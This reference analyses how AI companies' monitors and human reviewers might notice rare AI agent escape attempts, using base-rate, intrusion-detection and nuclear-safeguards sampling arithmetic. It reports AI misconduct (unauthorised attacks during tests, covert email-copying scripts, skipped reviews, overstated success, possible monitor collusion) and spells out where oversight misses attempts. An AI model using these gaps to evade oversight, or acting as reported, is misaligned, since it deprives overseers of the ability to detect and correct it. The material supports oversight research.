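# The chance of noticing a rare AI escape attempt when monitoring and human review are limited

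## How an escape attempt comes to be noticed, stage by stage

Companies that develop AI systems now run far more AI activity than their staff can read, so other AI systems read most of it and people read only a small share. This reference examines whether anyone would know if, in a rare case, an AI agent tried to get outside its limits and failed.

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools. It receives a task in words, takes a step such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next step. It repeats this many times, often with nobody watching. Inside AI companies, agents write code, run experiments and test other models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, says that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering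 work at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, and they produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments). The report estimates that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read that output.

An escape attempt is an agent's unauthorised effort to act outside its limits, for instance by leaving an isolated test environment. The extreme case is a takeover attempt, in which an AI system tries to make its operators unable to stop or correct it.

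### Who reads what

Each agent run leaves a transcript of what the agent was told, what it did and what happened as a result. The trade news site IT Brief UK reported that transcripts from OpenAI's standard internal coding deployments include the full conversation, the agent's tool calls and their outputs, and the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Some systems don't keep this reasoning, which makes their transcripts much harder to interpret.

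A monitor is an automated system, usually another AI model, that reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide what to do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this division of labour and stresses that the review happens offline, after the agent has acted, so it can reveal an attempt but cannot block it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) presents a composite AI company that runs such a system. In one common arrangement, a single monitor reads almost all internal coding traffic. In the composite company, some tens of cases a week go to people and, where the delay is specified, they do so about half an hour after the interaction ends. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that under 0.01% of agent activity reaches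 dedicated human safety review.

Several measures describe how well this works, and they are easy to mix up because each takes a share of a different group.

- The catch rate is the share of attempts, real or staged, that the monitor flags. Statisticians call it recall or sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a real attempt.
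- The base rate is how often attempts occur among all transcripts, before any monitoring.

A monitor can catch most escape attempts and still have low precision, meaning that few of its flags are real attempts. When attempts are very rare, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. This matters because the audit budget limits how many transcripts people can examine in a given period. A company can make its monitor more sensitive by changing the threshold, but the same reviewers then have more flags to check.

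Companies also have to choose which model does the monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. To reduce the risk of collusion, companies can use a trusted monitor, a model that its operators judge unlikely to side with the agent it watches. Trusted monitors are usually weaker models, so they may understand less of what they read than a more capable monitor would.

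### The stages

**Coverage.** A monitor can notice an attempt only if it reads the activity involved. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that strong monitors are expensive to run, so developers often apply cheap ones broadly and reserve the better ones for work they consider risky. An attempt can therefore fall outside coverage because nobody thought that kind of work needed watching. This can happen even when overall coverage is high. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

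**Logging.** The transcript has to contain the attempt. When METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, investigated that same attack, they estimated that around 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because software environments had reset or runs had ended early. What the log includes also affects how well a monitor performs. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR study in which access to the agent's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52% to 80%.

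**Flagging.** The monitor has to mark the transcript as suspicious. The catch rate describes this stage, and companies have published more about it than about any other. They estimate the catch rate using staged attacks, which are harmful transcripts that testers produce on purpose.

**Filtering.** Before a person sees the monitor's flags, further automated steps often sort them, discard apparent false alarms and summarise the rest. These steps will sometimes discard a real alarm. GovAI criticises current reporting because a company may publish how often its monitor flags staged attacks but omit how many of the flagged transcripts reach human review.

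**Reading.** No one learns of a flagged attempt until a person opens the flag, and how soon that happens depends on how many other flags are waiting. This wait is part of the detection lag, the time between an attempt and its recognition. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until two and a half hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues use the case to argue that companies should report the time to a remedy as well as the time to an alert. They also point out that a serious incident would produce a surge of flags, which would lengthen the queue when speed matters most.

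**Recognition.** The reviewer has to understand what the transcript shows. This stage has been tested the least. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no comparable published test of the human reviewers behind such systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a test in which reviewers are given samples of completed work and asked to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The tester would measure how accurate the reconstruction was, how long it took and how confident the reviewer felt. Confidence is worth measuring separately because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong explanation will close the case.

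Attribution, establishing which AI system carried out an action and who was running it, is a further step. A company looking at its own transcripts usually has much of this information already, while an outside target may have only the traffic it received. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI noticed agents probing its website but could not independently confirm which model they ran on, according to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a post on the Russian-language blog andreyex.ru that relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Trajectory Labs, the company that had been running the agents in an experiment, provided the identification. The blog is a weak source for the details, but targets commonly notice an intrusion without learning who is behind it.

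### Multiplying the links

The detection probability is the chance that an attempt passes every stage from coverage to recognition. It is a product:

P(detected) = P(covered) × P(logged | covered) × P(flagged | covered and logged) × P(kept | all earlier stages) × P(read | all earlier stages) × P(recognised | all earlier stages)

The vertical bar means "given that". The figures below cover the stages up to the point where a person reads the transcript. They are invented, and no company has published a full set of real ones.

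| Link | Invented probability | Attempts left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor covers the activity | 0.9 | 90 |
| The log is complete | 0.95 | about 86 |
| The monitor flags it | 0.8 | about 68 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 0.7 | about 48 |
| A person reads it | 0.8 | about 38 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.38. People would therefore never see about 62 of every 100 attempts, even though none of the probabilities looks alarming alone. They must also recognize the attempts they do see, which can only lower the 0.38.

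Each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it because the stages are not independent. Suppose a company tests its reviewers on a random mix of staged attacks and finds that they recognise half. The real attempts that reach those reviewers have already passed a monitor and a filter, so they will tend to be blatant, and the reviewers should recognise more than half of them. Multiplying by one half would therefore make the result too low. The result can also be too high, for example if it uses a reading rate measured in a quiet week for the week of an incident.

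Even the first stage, coverage, is conditional on an attempt having taken place. It is therefore the share of attempts that a monitor reads, which can differ from the share of all traffic it reads. If unmonitored work makes up a thousandth of the traffic but is where agents have the most freedom and the hardest tasks, it could contain far more than a thousandth of the attempts.

The chance of detection is a product of probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. In the invented example, the filters keep 0.7 of the flagged attempts, so even a perfect monitor would leave the total below 0.7. Quoting a monitor's catch rate as the chance of detection ignores the losses at other stages. Improving one stage raises the total in proportion, but it doesn't recover attempts lost at another.

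Separate routes to discovery add to the chance of noticing an attempt. An employee may stumble on odd behaviour, or the target may notice first, as Epoch AI did. A second monitor also helps if it catches attempts the existing one misses. Two monitors built on similar models may miss the same attempts, in which case the second adds cost but improves detection little.

The actual chance of noticing an escape attempt can be estimated by measuring each stage separately or by testing the whole process at once. For the first method, GovAI asks companies to report the fraction of model output that they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of staged attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time lag. For the second, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all agent activity and counting how many get past both monitors and people.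 American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to them. Testing the whole process avoids having to work out how each stage's detection rate depends on the earlier stages, but it shows less about where detection fails. It probably also overstates how well the system works, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

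### Unseen, misread, recognised

A failed attempt can end in three ways. It may be lost at some stage before a person reads it, a person may read it and mistake it for something else, or a person may read it and recognise it. Discussions of AI incidents often use the word "detected" without distinguishing these outcomes. This obscures the misread case most, because the monitoring appears to have worked if the attempt was flagged and someone looked at it.

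Reviewers can easily misread an escape attempt because the innocent explanations are usually right. A program that turns up where it should not be is most often the result of a configuration fault. Agents under test also cheat just to get a good score, with no further aim. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for the July 2026 actions, calling them "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations" in its technical report, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That may well be correct. But a reviewer who sees many such cases will come to expect the next one to be the same, and an attempt with a different motive might leave a very similar transcript.

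Sometimes a company sees the behaviour clearly but cannot tell what it was. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads), but said it was uncertain.

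The distinction matters because of a common hope about AI risk, that early failures will serve as warnings. The first systems that try to escape will be clumsy, the argument goes, so people will catch them and companies and governments will have time to respond. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that OpenAI described the July incident as a "warning shot". But an escape attempt can serve as a warning only if people recognise it as one. If nobody notices a failed attempt, people have the same evidence as if there had been none, so a year with no detected attempts is weak reassurance unless the detection probability is high. Mistaking a failed attempt for a bug could do more harm, because engineers may then remove the symptom that would have exposed the next attempt and leave its cause in place.

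If each escape attempt has an independent chance of being noticed, repeated attempts make it likely that at least one will be. This does not hold when attempts are missed for systematic reasons. If no monitor covers a certain kind of run, the hundredth attempt there is as hard to notice as the first. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If that is right, warnings may become rarer as attempts become more serious.

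No confirmed takeover attempt by an AI system is on record. The nearest published assessment of whether one could begin is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which are sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. This conclusion concerns what could happen, and the base rate of real attempts remains unknown.

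For now, the incidents of 2026 have to serve as evidence. Pistillo and colleagues class them as "bounded" loss of control, meaning that they could do great damage but people can still contain them, perhaps at great cost. They are good evidence about how detection works because they involve monitors in actual use, incomplete logs, and staff with other work to do. We can learn from them which stage failed and how long people took to recognize the problem.

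Publicly known incidents are poor evidence of how often attempts occur, because they include only those that somebody noticed and disclosed. They may also be a small part of what companies have found. In September 2026, the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour (Parekh, 2026). The incidents also don't show how often monitors would catch an agent set on staying hidden. An agent pursuing a test score has less reason to hide than one that expects its operators to shut it down, so a monitor's record against score-seeking agents probably overstates how well it would do against a takeover attempt.

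## False alarms when attacks are rare: the lesson of computer intrusion detection

Computer security faced the problem of rare attacks and scarce reviewers decades before companies had AI agents to watch. An intrusion detection system reads the records that computers and networks produce and raises an alarm when activity resembles an attack. A security officer then decides whether the attack is real. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system more than missed attacks do.

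The fallacy in the title is the common mistake of judging a test result by the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. In a population of a million, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 sick people but also flags 9,999 healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

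### Bayes' rule and Axelsson's figures

The same reasoning gives a formula for precision. Call the base rate b, the catch rate c and the false-positive rate f. Out of all items, a share b × c are attacks that the monitor flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are harmless items that it flags by mistake. Precision is the flagged attacks divided by everything flagged:

Precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

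This is Bayes' rule. When attacks are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so there are about b × c / f real flags for every false one. So even a monitor that catches every attack needs a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate for half of its flags to be real.

Axelsson applied the rule to an imaginary office with a few dozen computers and one security officer, who also has other duties. The computers produce a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records come from intrusions and the base rate is 0.00002. The table shows the calculations for three of his cases.

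| Catch rate | False-positive rate | Intrusion records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | about 10 | about 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | about 10 | about 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | about 1,000 | about 2% |

The 1999 paper misprints the first result as "0.66%", although its text correctly describes it as about two thirds of all alarms. Axelsson corrected the figure to 66% in the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

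Cutting the catch rate by almost a third lowers precision by only nine percentage points, while raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold makes nearly every alarm false. Axelsson admitted that his base rate was a guess, but the pattern holds for any base rate that is low enough. He expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions would not increase as quickly.

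He also worked out the chance that a record is harmless when no alarm sounds. In the imaginary office it is about 99.998%, but this isn't evidence that the detector works. The chance is high only because intrusions are rare, and it would be the same if the detector caught nothing.

Axelsson compared published test results for real detectors with the required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Several systems produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, which would leave between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand real. A few came close, including the best entrant in an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA. That evaluation used simulated traffic, and catch rates fell sharply when testers tried attacks that were new to the systems. False alarms did not rise, but Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had changed only the attacks and not the harmless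 background traffic. A company that measures its AI monitor on last month's coding work could similarly be misled about how well the monitor will perform once its agents start on a different kind of task.

### From audit records to agent transcripts

As an invented example, suppose that a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts, 10 of which contain an escape attempt. The monitor has a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 9 of the attempts and about 10,000 harmless transcripts, so its precision is about 0.09%, or one real attempt in every 1,100 flags.

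Now suppose that people have time to read 500 of the flags, or about 5%, and pick them at random. Each attempt then has a chance of 0.9 × 0.05, or about 4.5%, of reaching a reader. Without the monitor, if reviewers picked 500 transcripts at random from the full 10 million, that chance would be 0.005%, about 900 times lower.

Overall accuracy, the share of transcripts that the monitor classifies correctly, is misleading here. This monitor makes about 10,000 mistakes in 10 million, so it is 99.9% accurate. A monitor that never flagged anything would make only 10 mistakes and be 99.9999% accurate.

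The audit budget determines how many false alarms the company can handle. If people can read 500 flags out of 10 million transcripts, they can read every flag only if the false-positive rate is at most 0.005%, a twentieth of the rate in the example. The relevant figure is therefore the monitor's catch rate when its threshold is strict enough to meet that limit.

Suppose the stricter threshold cuts the catch rate from 90% to 40% but lets people read everything the monitor flags. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of reaching a reader, nearly nine times the earlier 4.5%. The stricter setting would be better as long as its catch rate stayed above 4.5%.

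A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's catch rate against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Axelsson explains that a sensible detector's curve has no dips, because wherever there was one, choosing at random between two other thresholds would do better. Each further loosening of the threshold therefore adds fewer catches per extra false alarm than the one before. So once there are more flags than reviewers can read, loosening the threshold further doesn't raise the chance that they read a given attempt, as long as they choose flags at random.

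If a company's agents produce ten times as many transcripts and it hires no more reviewers, the highest false-positive rate those reviewers can handle falls to 0.0005%. This happens even if the number of escape attempts also grows tenfold, in which case an unchanged monitor's precision would stay the same.

A false-positive rate also means little unless we know what unit it applies to. Axelsson raised the choice of unit as an open problem and settled on blocks of ten audit records. For agents, the unit might be a single action, a transcript or a whole project. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors were independent, it would flag about 18% of harmless transcripts that contain 200 actions each. In the example above, that would be 1.8 million false alarms instead of 10,000.

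### Ranking flags and filtering them again

Most monitors produce a score, so reviewers can start with the highest-scoring flags instead of choosing at random, and stop when their time runs out. Reading the top 500 has the same effect as setting the strict threshold described above, but nobody has to work out the threshold in advance.

Ranking helps only if the real attempts score higher than the false alarms, and the most important ones may not. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025), a paper on tracing attacks through system records, discusses security tools that rank alerts by statistical signs such as how unusual an event is. These tools do poorly against intruders who use a system's own legitimate commands, because their activity looks ordinary. An AI agent also does nearly everything with tools that its operators gave it. Reviewers who start at the top of the ranking would then find the blatant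 attempts first and might never reach the subtle ones. Choosing flagged transcripts at random is less efficient but gives each one some chance of being read.

A second filter can examine the flags more closely before people see them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it discards 97% of the false alarms and keeps 80% of the flagged attempts. That leaves about 300 false alarms and 7 attempts, few enough for the reviewers to read them all. An attempt's chance of reaching a reviewer rises from 4.5% to 72% (0.9 × 0.8). However, the filter also discards about two attempts that the monitor caught, and nobody will review those.

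Roelofs (2024) reports that this approach worked well at a company with more than 50,000 employees, where a second-stage model that combined weak signals from many alerts found all 592 attacks and raised only 2 false alarms. Somebody had already identified those 592 attacks, so we can't tell from this result how many unidentified ones the model missed. It does show that a stream of poor alerts can contain enough information to pick out the real attacks. With AI transcripts, a filter built on a model similar to the monitor's may make the same mistakes as the monitor, in which case it couldn't discard 97% of the false alarms.

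### How security teams live with the overload

Organisations now run security operations centres, where analysts work through alerts in shifts. According to *Cutting the Fuse*, a typical large company's centre may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed the alerts of one real centre. Only about 0.01% of that centre's daily alerts were linked to true attacks, according to a survey of 119 publications by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. The monitor in the invented example, with 0.09%, would be doing nine times better.

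The gap between "over half" and "nearly all" probably comes partly from different definitions of a false alarm. An alert may correctly report a failed attack, or a risky setting that the organisation has chosen to accept. Analysts may not call either a false alarm, but neither is a successful attack.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rules at a security operations centre, found that broad rules, which people write in the belief that they will cover more attacks, create significantly more work. So do rules that don't separate successful attacks from unsuccessful ones. A busy security team can sensibly stop looking at attacks that its defences have already blocked. A company monitoring AI agents needs to treat failed escape attempts differently, because they could serve as warnings.

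When analysts have more alerts than they can investigate, Ndichu and colleagues report, they suppress whole categories of alert with blanket rules, skim by severity, and rely on the severity scores that their tools assign. Each shortcut saves time but makes some attacks easier to miss. Ndichu and colleagues propose that centres track the "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. In the invented example, where reviewers read 500 of about 10,000 flags, this rate would be 95%. They also recommend testing ranking tools at a cut-off that matches the number of alerts analysts can handle in a day, for the same reason as in the audit-budget argument. Their survey found many systems that do well on public test data, but few studies showing that these systems perform well in working centres.

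### Attention when nearly every alert is false

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers judge each flag they open equally well, however many false ones came before. Axelsson doubted this. He had no experiments from computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

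Layman and Roden (2023) tested the idea in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They asked 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, to play junior analysts. Each alarm reported that one user had logged in from two distant cities within a short time, and the volunteer decided whether to escalate it to a senior colleague. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, while the other saw 7 true and 43 false (86% false). Nobody told the volunteers how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right.

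The volunteers in the 86% group took about 40% longer, and the median precision of their escalations was 0.33, against 0.80 in the other group. The median share of true alarms caught was similar in both groups, at 0.86 against 0.83. The means were 0.69 and 0.78. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only seven true alarms per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

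Much of the drop in precision again follows from Bayes' rule. A reviewer who escalated 80% of true alarms and 25% of false ones in both groups would have a precision of about 0.76 in the first and 0.34 in the second, close to what Layman and Roden measured, without any change in judgement. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms take up reviewers' time than that they impair judgement, at least in a session of under an hour.

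At more extreme ratios, people do start to miss things. Layman and Roden cite an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which detection got worse when 99% of emails were harmless. Psychologists who study visual search call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports the same effect in professional work. Researchers added test cases to the normal workload of a practice of 14 radiologists, and with these included, about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancer was common.

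These figures may not carry over to reading transcripts, which is slower and more deliberate than scanning images. But real cases are far rarer for the reviewers in the invented example than they were for the radiologists. Fewer than one flag in a thousand is real, so after reading 500 flags, the reviewers are more likely than not to have seen no real attempt.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, such as making people wait before answering or showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. In the paper's own experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in a tenth of the ordinary trials. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and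 told them afterwards where it was.

A company could do something similar by adding staged attacks to its reviewers' queue. However, in further experiments, Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters and found that the extra trials mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared most often in those trials. Staged attacks might therefore train reviewers to spot the kind of attempt their colleagues had imagined, and nobody has a confirmed takeover attempt to model them on.

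### Estimating the base rate for AI

Nobody knows how often AI agents try to escape their limits. In the invented example, reviewers have close to a 4.5% chance of reading any particular attempt, whether the 10 million transcripts contain 1 attempt or 100. But the number of attempts does affect precision, and how much reviewers can learn from a month in which they find none. If there were 100 attempts, they would expect to read four or five, so finding none would be informative, but if there were only one, they would probably find nothing anyway.

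Counting misconduct in real use is one way to bound the base rate. In 2026, researchers used AI models to judge 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, with people checking some of the results. They found severe cases of agents weakening a review or monitoring process without permission, for example by merging unapproved code, in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents overstating their success at about the same rate.

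Using that 2% as the base rate for escape attempts would be a mistake. The table shows how the example monitor, with its 90% catch rate and 0.1% false-positive rate, would perform on 10 million transcripts at different base rates.

| Base rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (2%) | 180,000 | 9,800 | about 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | about 10,000 | about 47% |
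| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | about 10,000 | about 0.09% |

A company that tested its monitor on common misconduct could find that 95% of flags were justified and conclude that it had no false-alarm problem. If the same monitor were used to detect something that happens once in a million transcripts, more than 99.9% of its flags would be false alarms.

Milder misconduct is also a poor guide to escape attempts because it has different causes. The agents that skipped reviews were often overeager and decided that a change was too small to justify the full procedure. An agent trying to escape would need some other reason, so one tendency could weaken while the other grew stronger. Training that makes agents more careful about procedure might reduce skipped reviews and leave escape attempts as common as before. Skipped reviews also depend on opportunity.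 Many coding sessions have no review to skip, and nearly half of the severe cases of skipped review came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. The count also includes only what the transcript itself could prove, so it overrepresents misconduct done openly.

Counting escape attempts directly would avoid relying on a proxy, but it would take a very large sample. If researchers searched 8,600 sessions perfectly and found no attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,900, or about 3,500 attempts in 10 million transcripts.

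Another approach is to extrapolate from tests. A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A prompt that yields a harmless answer once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of yielding a harmful one, and across millions of prompts such small chances add up. The researchers measure these probabilities on a small set of prompts and use them to forecast the highest ones in a much larger set.

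To do this they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, gives them reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores:

log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + k

Here a and k are constants, and a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds, s = −(log n + k) / a. The researchers estimate a and k from the ten highest scores in the small set, then put a larger n into this formula.

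Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. They varied the model's standing instructions and forecast how many would lead it to choose such an option, using only test sets in which none had. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for a simpler statistical method.

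An error of that size would turn an expected 10 attempts into 1 or 100. That is still much better than having no estimate, but the method has not been tested on a case like this one. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in scale, and going from 1,000 test runs to 10 million transcripts is a ten-thousandfold increase. They also assumed that the test prompts resemble those in real use, and they caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work. An escape attempt by an agent would usually take many steps, so measuring its probability would mean repeating whole runs many times, which takes far more compute than repeating a single answer. And if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the highest scores in the test set will be too low, and so will the forecast.

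## How many records to inspect: the lesson of nuclear safeguards

Inspectors who cannot examine everything can choose the chance of detection they want and calculate how much they have to examine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this when it checks that countries have not diverted civilian nuclear material (secretly removed it, possibly to make weapons). A single fuel plant can hold tens of thousands of containers, too many to open and measure one by one.

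### The IAEA's targets

The IAEA first decides what amount of nuclear material matters. It calls this a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* gives the figure as 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

The IAEA then sets the chance of noticing that a given amount of nuclear material is missing. The 2001 edition of its glossary gives two levels for checks on nuclear accounts, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. A 20% chance is small, but inspectors supplement sampling with seals and cameras, which cover the periods when no inspector is present.

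The IAEA also sets time limits for detection, called timeliness goals. In 2001 these were one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium. The IAEA based the goals on how long a country would need to turn each material into metal weapon components, but they match those estimates only loosely. The estimate for plutonium that is already metal is 7 to 10 days, while the goal is one month.

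### From a target to a sample size

Suppose a company has N transcripts, k of which contain an escape attempt, and people read n transcripts chosen at random. The chance that they read at least one attempt is

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a things. The bottom of the fraction is the number of samples the reviewers could have drawn, and the top is the number of those samples that contain only harmless transcripts.

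A simpler formula is almost as accurate. Any one attempt has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of staying outside it. Treating the k attempts as independent gives

P(at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

This slightly understates the chance, because each attempt outside the sample takes up a place there and leaves fewer for the others.

To work backwards from a target, let β (beta) be the risk of missing every attempt that the company is willing to accept. The sample size is then

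n = N × (1 − β^(1/k))

For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05. The table shows the result for 10,000 transcripts.

| Attempts among 10,000 transcripts | Transcripts to read for a 95% chance | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |
| 10 | about 2,590 | 26% |
| 100 | about 295 | 3% |

A single escape attempt is by far the hardest to catch, because it could be in any transcript that reviewers leave unread. If there are a hundred attempts, reviewers can miss nearly all of them and still find one.

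The IAEA uses the same approximate formula. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact version would reduce the number of items inspectors need to check by at most three in any case relevant to safeguards.

In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. If 1,500 kg is missing, the inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one container with material missing. Taking that much would mean removing uranium from at least 75 containers, so k is 75 and the formula gives a sample of 470 containers, about 4% of the total.

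The sample can be this small only because 1,500 kg of uranium doesn't fit into a few containers. An AI agent's escape attempt has no such physical minimum and could fit into one transcript, in which case k is 1 and reviewers would have to read almost every transcript.

By the same formula, if the number of attempts stays at ten as a company's agents produce more transcripts, people always have to read about 26% of the transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one attempt. That would be 2.6 million out of 10 million. If attempts instead grow in proportion to transcripts, the number to read stays at roughly three divided by the base rate, which is 300 transcripts when one in a hundred contains an attempt and 3 million when one in a million does. Random reading therefore works well for finding common misconduct but is nearly useless for finding a handful of attempts.

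A monitor helps by concentrating the attempts in a smaller set of records. In the earlier false-alarm example, people read 500 of about 10,000 flags. Each of the ten attempts had only a 4.5% chance of being read, but the chance that at least one was read was about 37%. Without the monitor, that chance would have been 0.05%.

Noticing one attempt out of ten may be enough if all ten fail, because the company can then look for the others. But it is a poor target if an unnoticed attempt could succeed.

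### Reviewers who miss what they read

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every attempt they read. The IAEA treats recognition as a separate step. Selection probability is the chance that the sample includes a defective item, identification probability is the chance that the measurement reveals the defect, and detection probability combines the two. Inspectors who select enough items for a 90% selection probability may therefore have a detection probability below 90%.

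Call s the reviewers' sensitivity, the chance that they recognise an attempt in a transcript they read. The formula becomes

P(at least one recognised) ≈ 1 − (1 − s × n/N)^k

Suppose s is 50%. With ten attempts among 10,000 transcripts, reading 2,590 gives about a 75% chance of noticing at least one attempt, instead of 95%, and getting back to 95% means reading about 5,180. With a hundred attempts, the number to read doubles from about 295 to about 590. With one attempt, no sample is large enough, because even reading all 10,000 transcripts gives only a 50% chance.

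Inspectors face a similar trade-off between quick and careful checks. Suppose that a quick check of the fuel plant's containers reveals a theft only if more than 20% of the contents are missing. A diverter could take 4 kg from each container and pass every quick check, but would need 375 containers to collect 1,500 kg. In the 1982 manual's calculation, inspectors then have to measure only 96 containers precisely to have a 95% chance of finding one with material missing. An AI agent that misbehaves slightly in many runs is like this diverter. Reading a few transcripts very carefully could expose it when a quick look at many would not.

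The evidence also has to survive until somebody looks. For events that leave temporary traces, the IAEA calculates selection probability from how often inspectors check and how long the traces last. If a company keeps transcripts for 30 days but audits them every 90 days, then by each audit it has deleted two thirds of the transcripts written since the last one.

### Misses with a shared cause

If two reviewers each miss half of all attempts at random, perhaps because they are tired, both will miss a given attempt only a quarter of the time. But if neither understands the tool the agent was using, the second will miss the same attempts as the first. The IAEA makes this distinction for measurements. Random errors average out when inspectors repeat a measurement, but a systematic error, such as one caused by a badly calibrated scale, remains however often they weigh the container.

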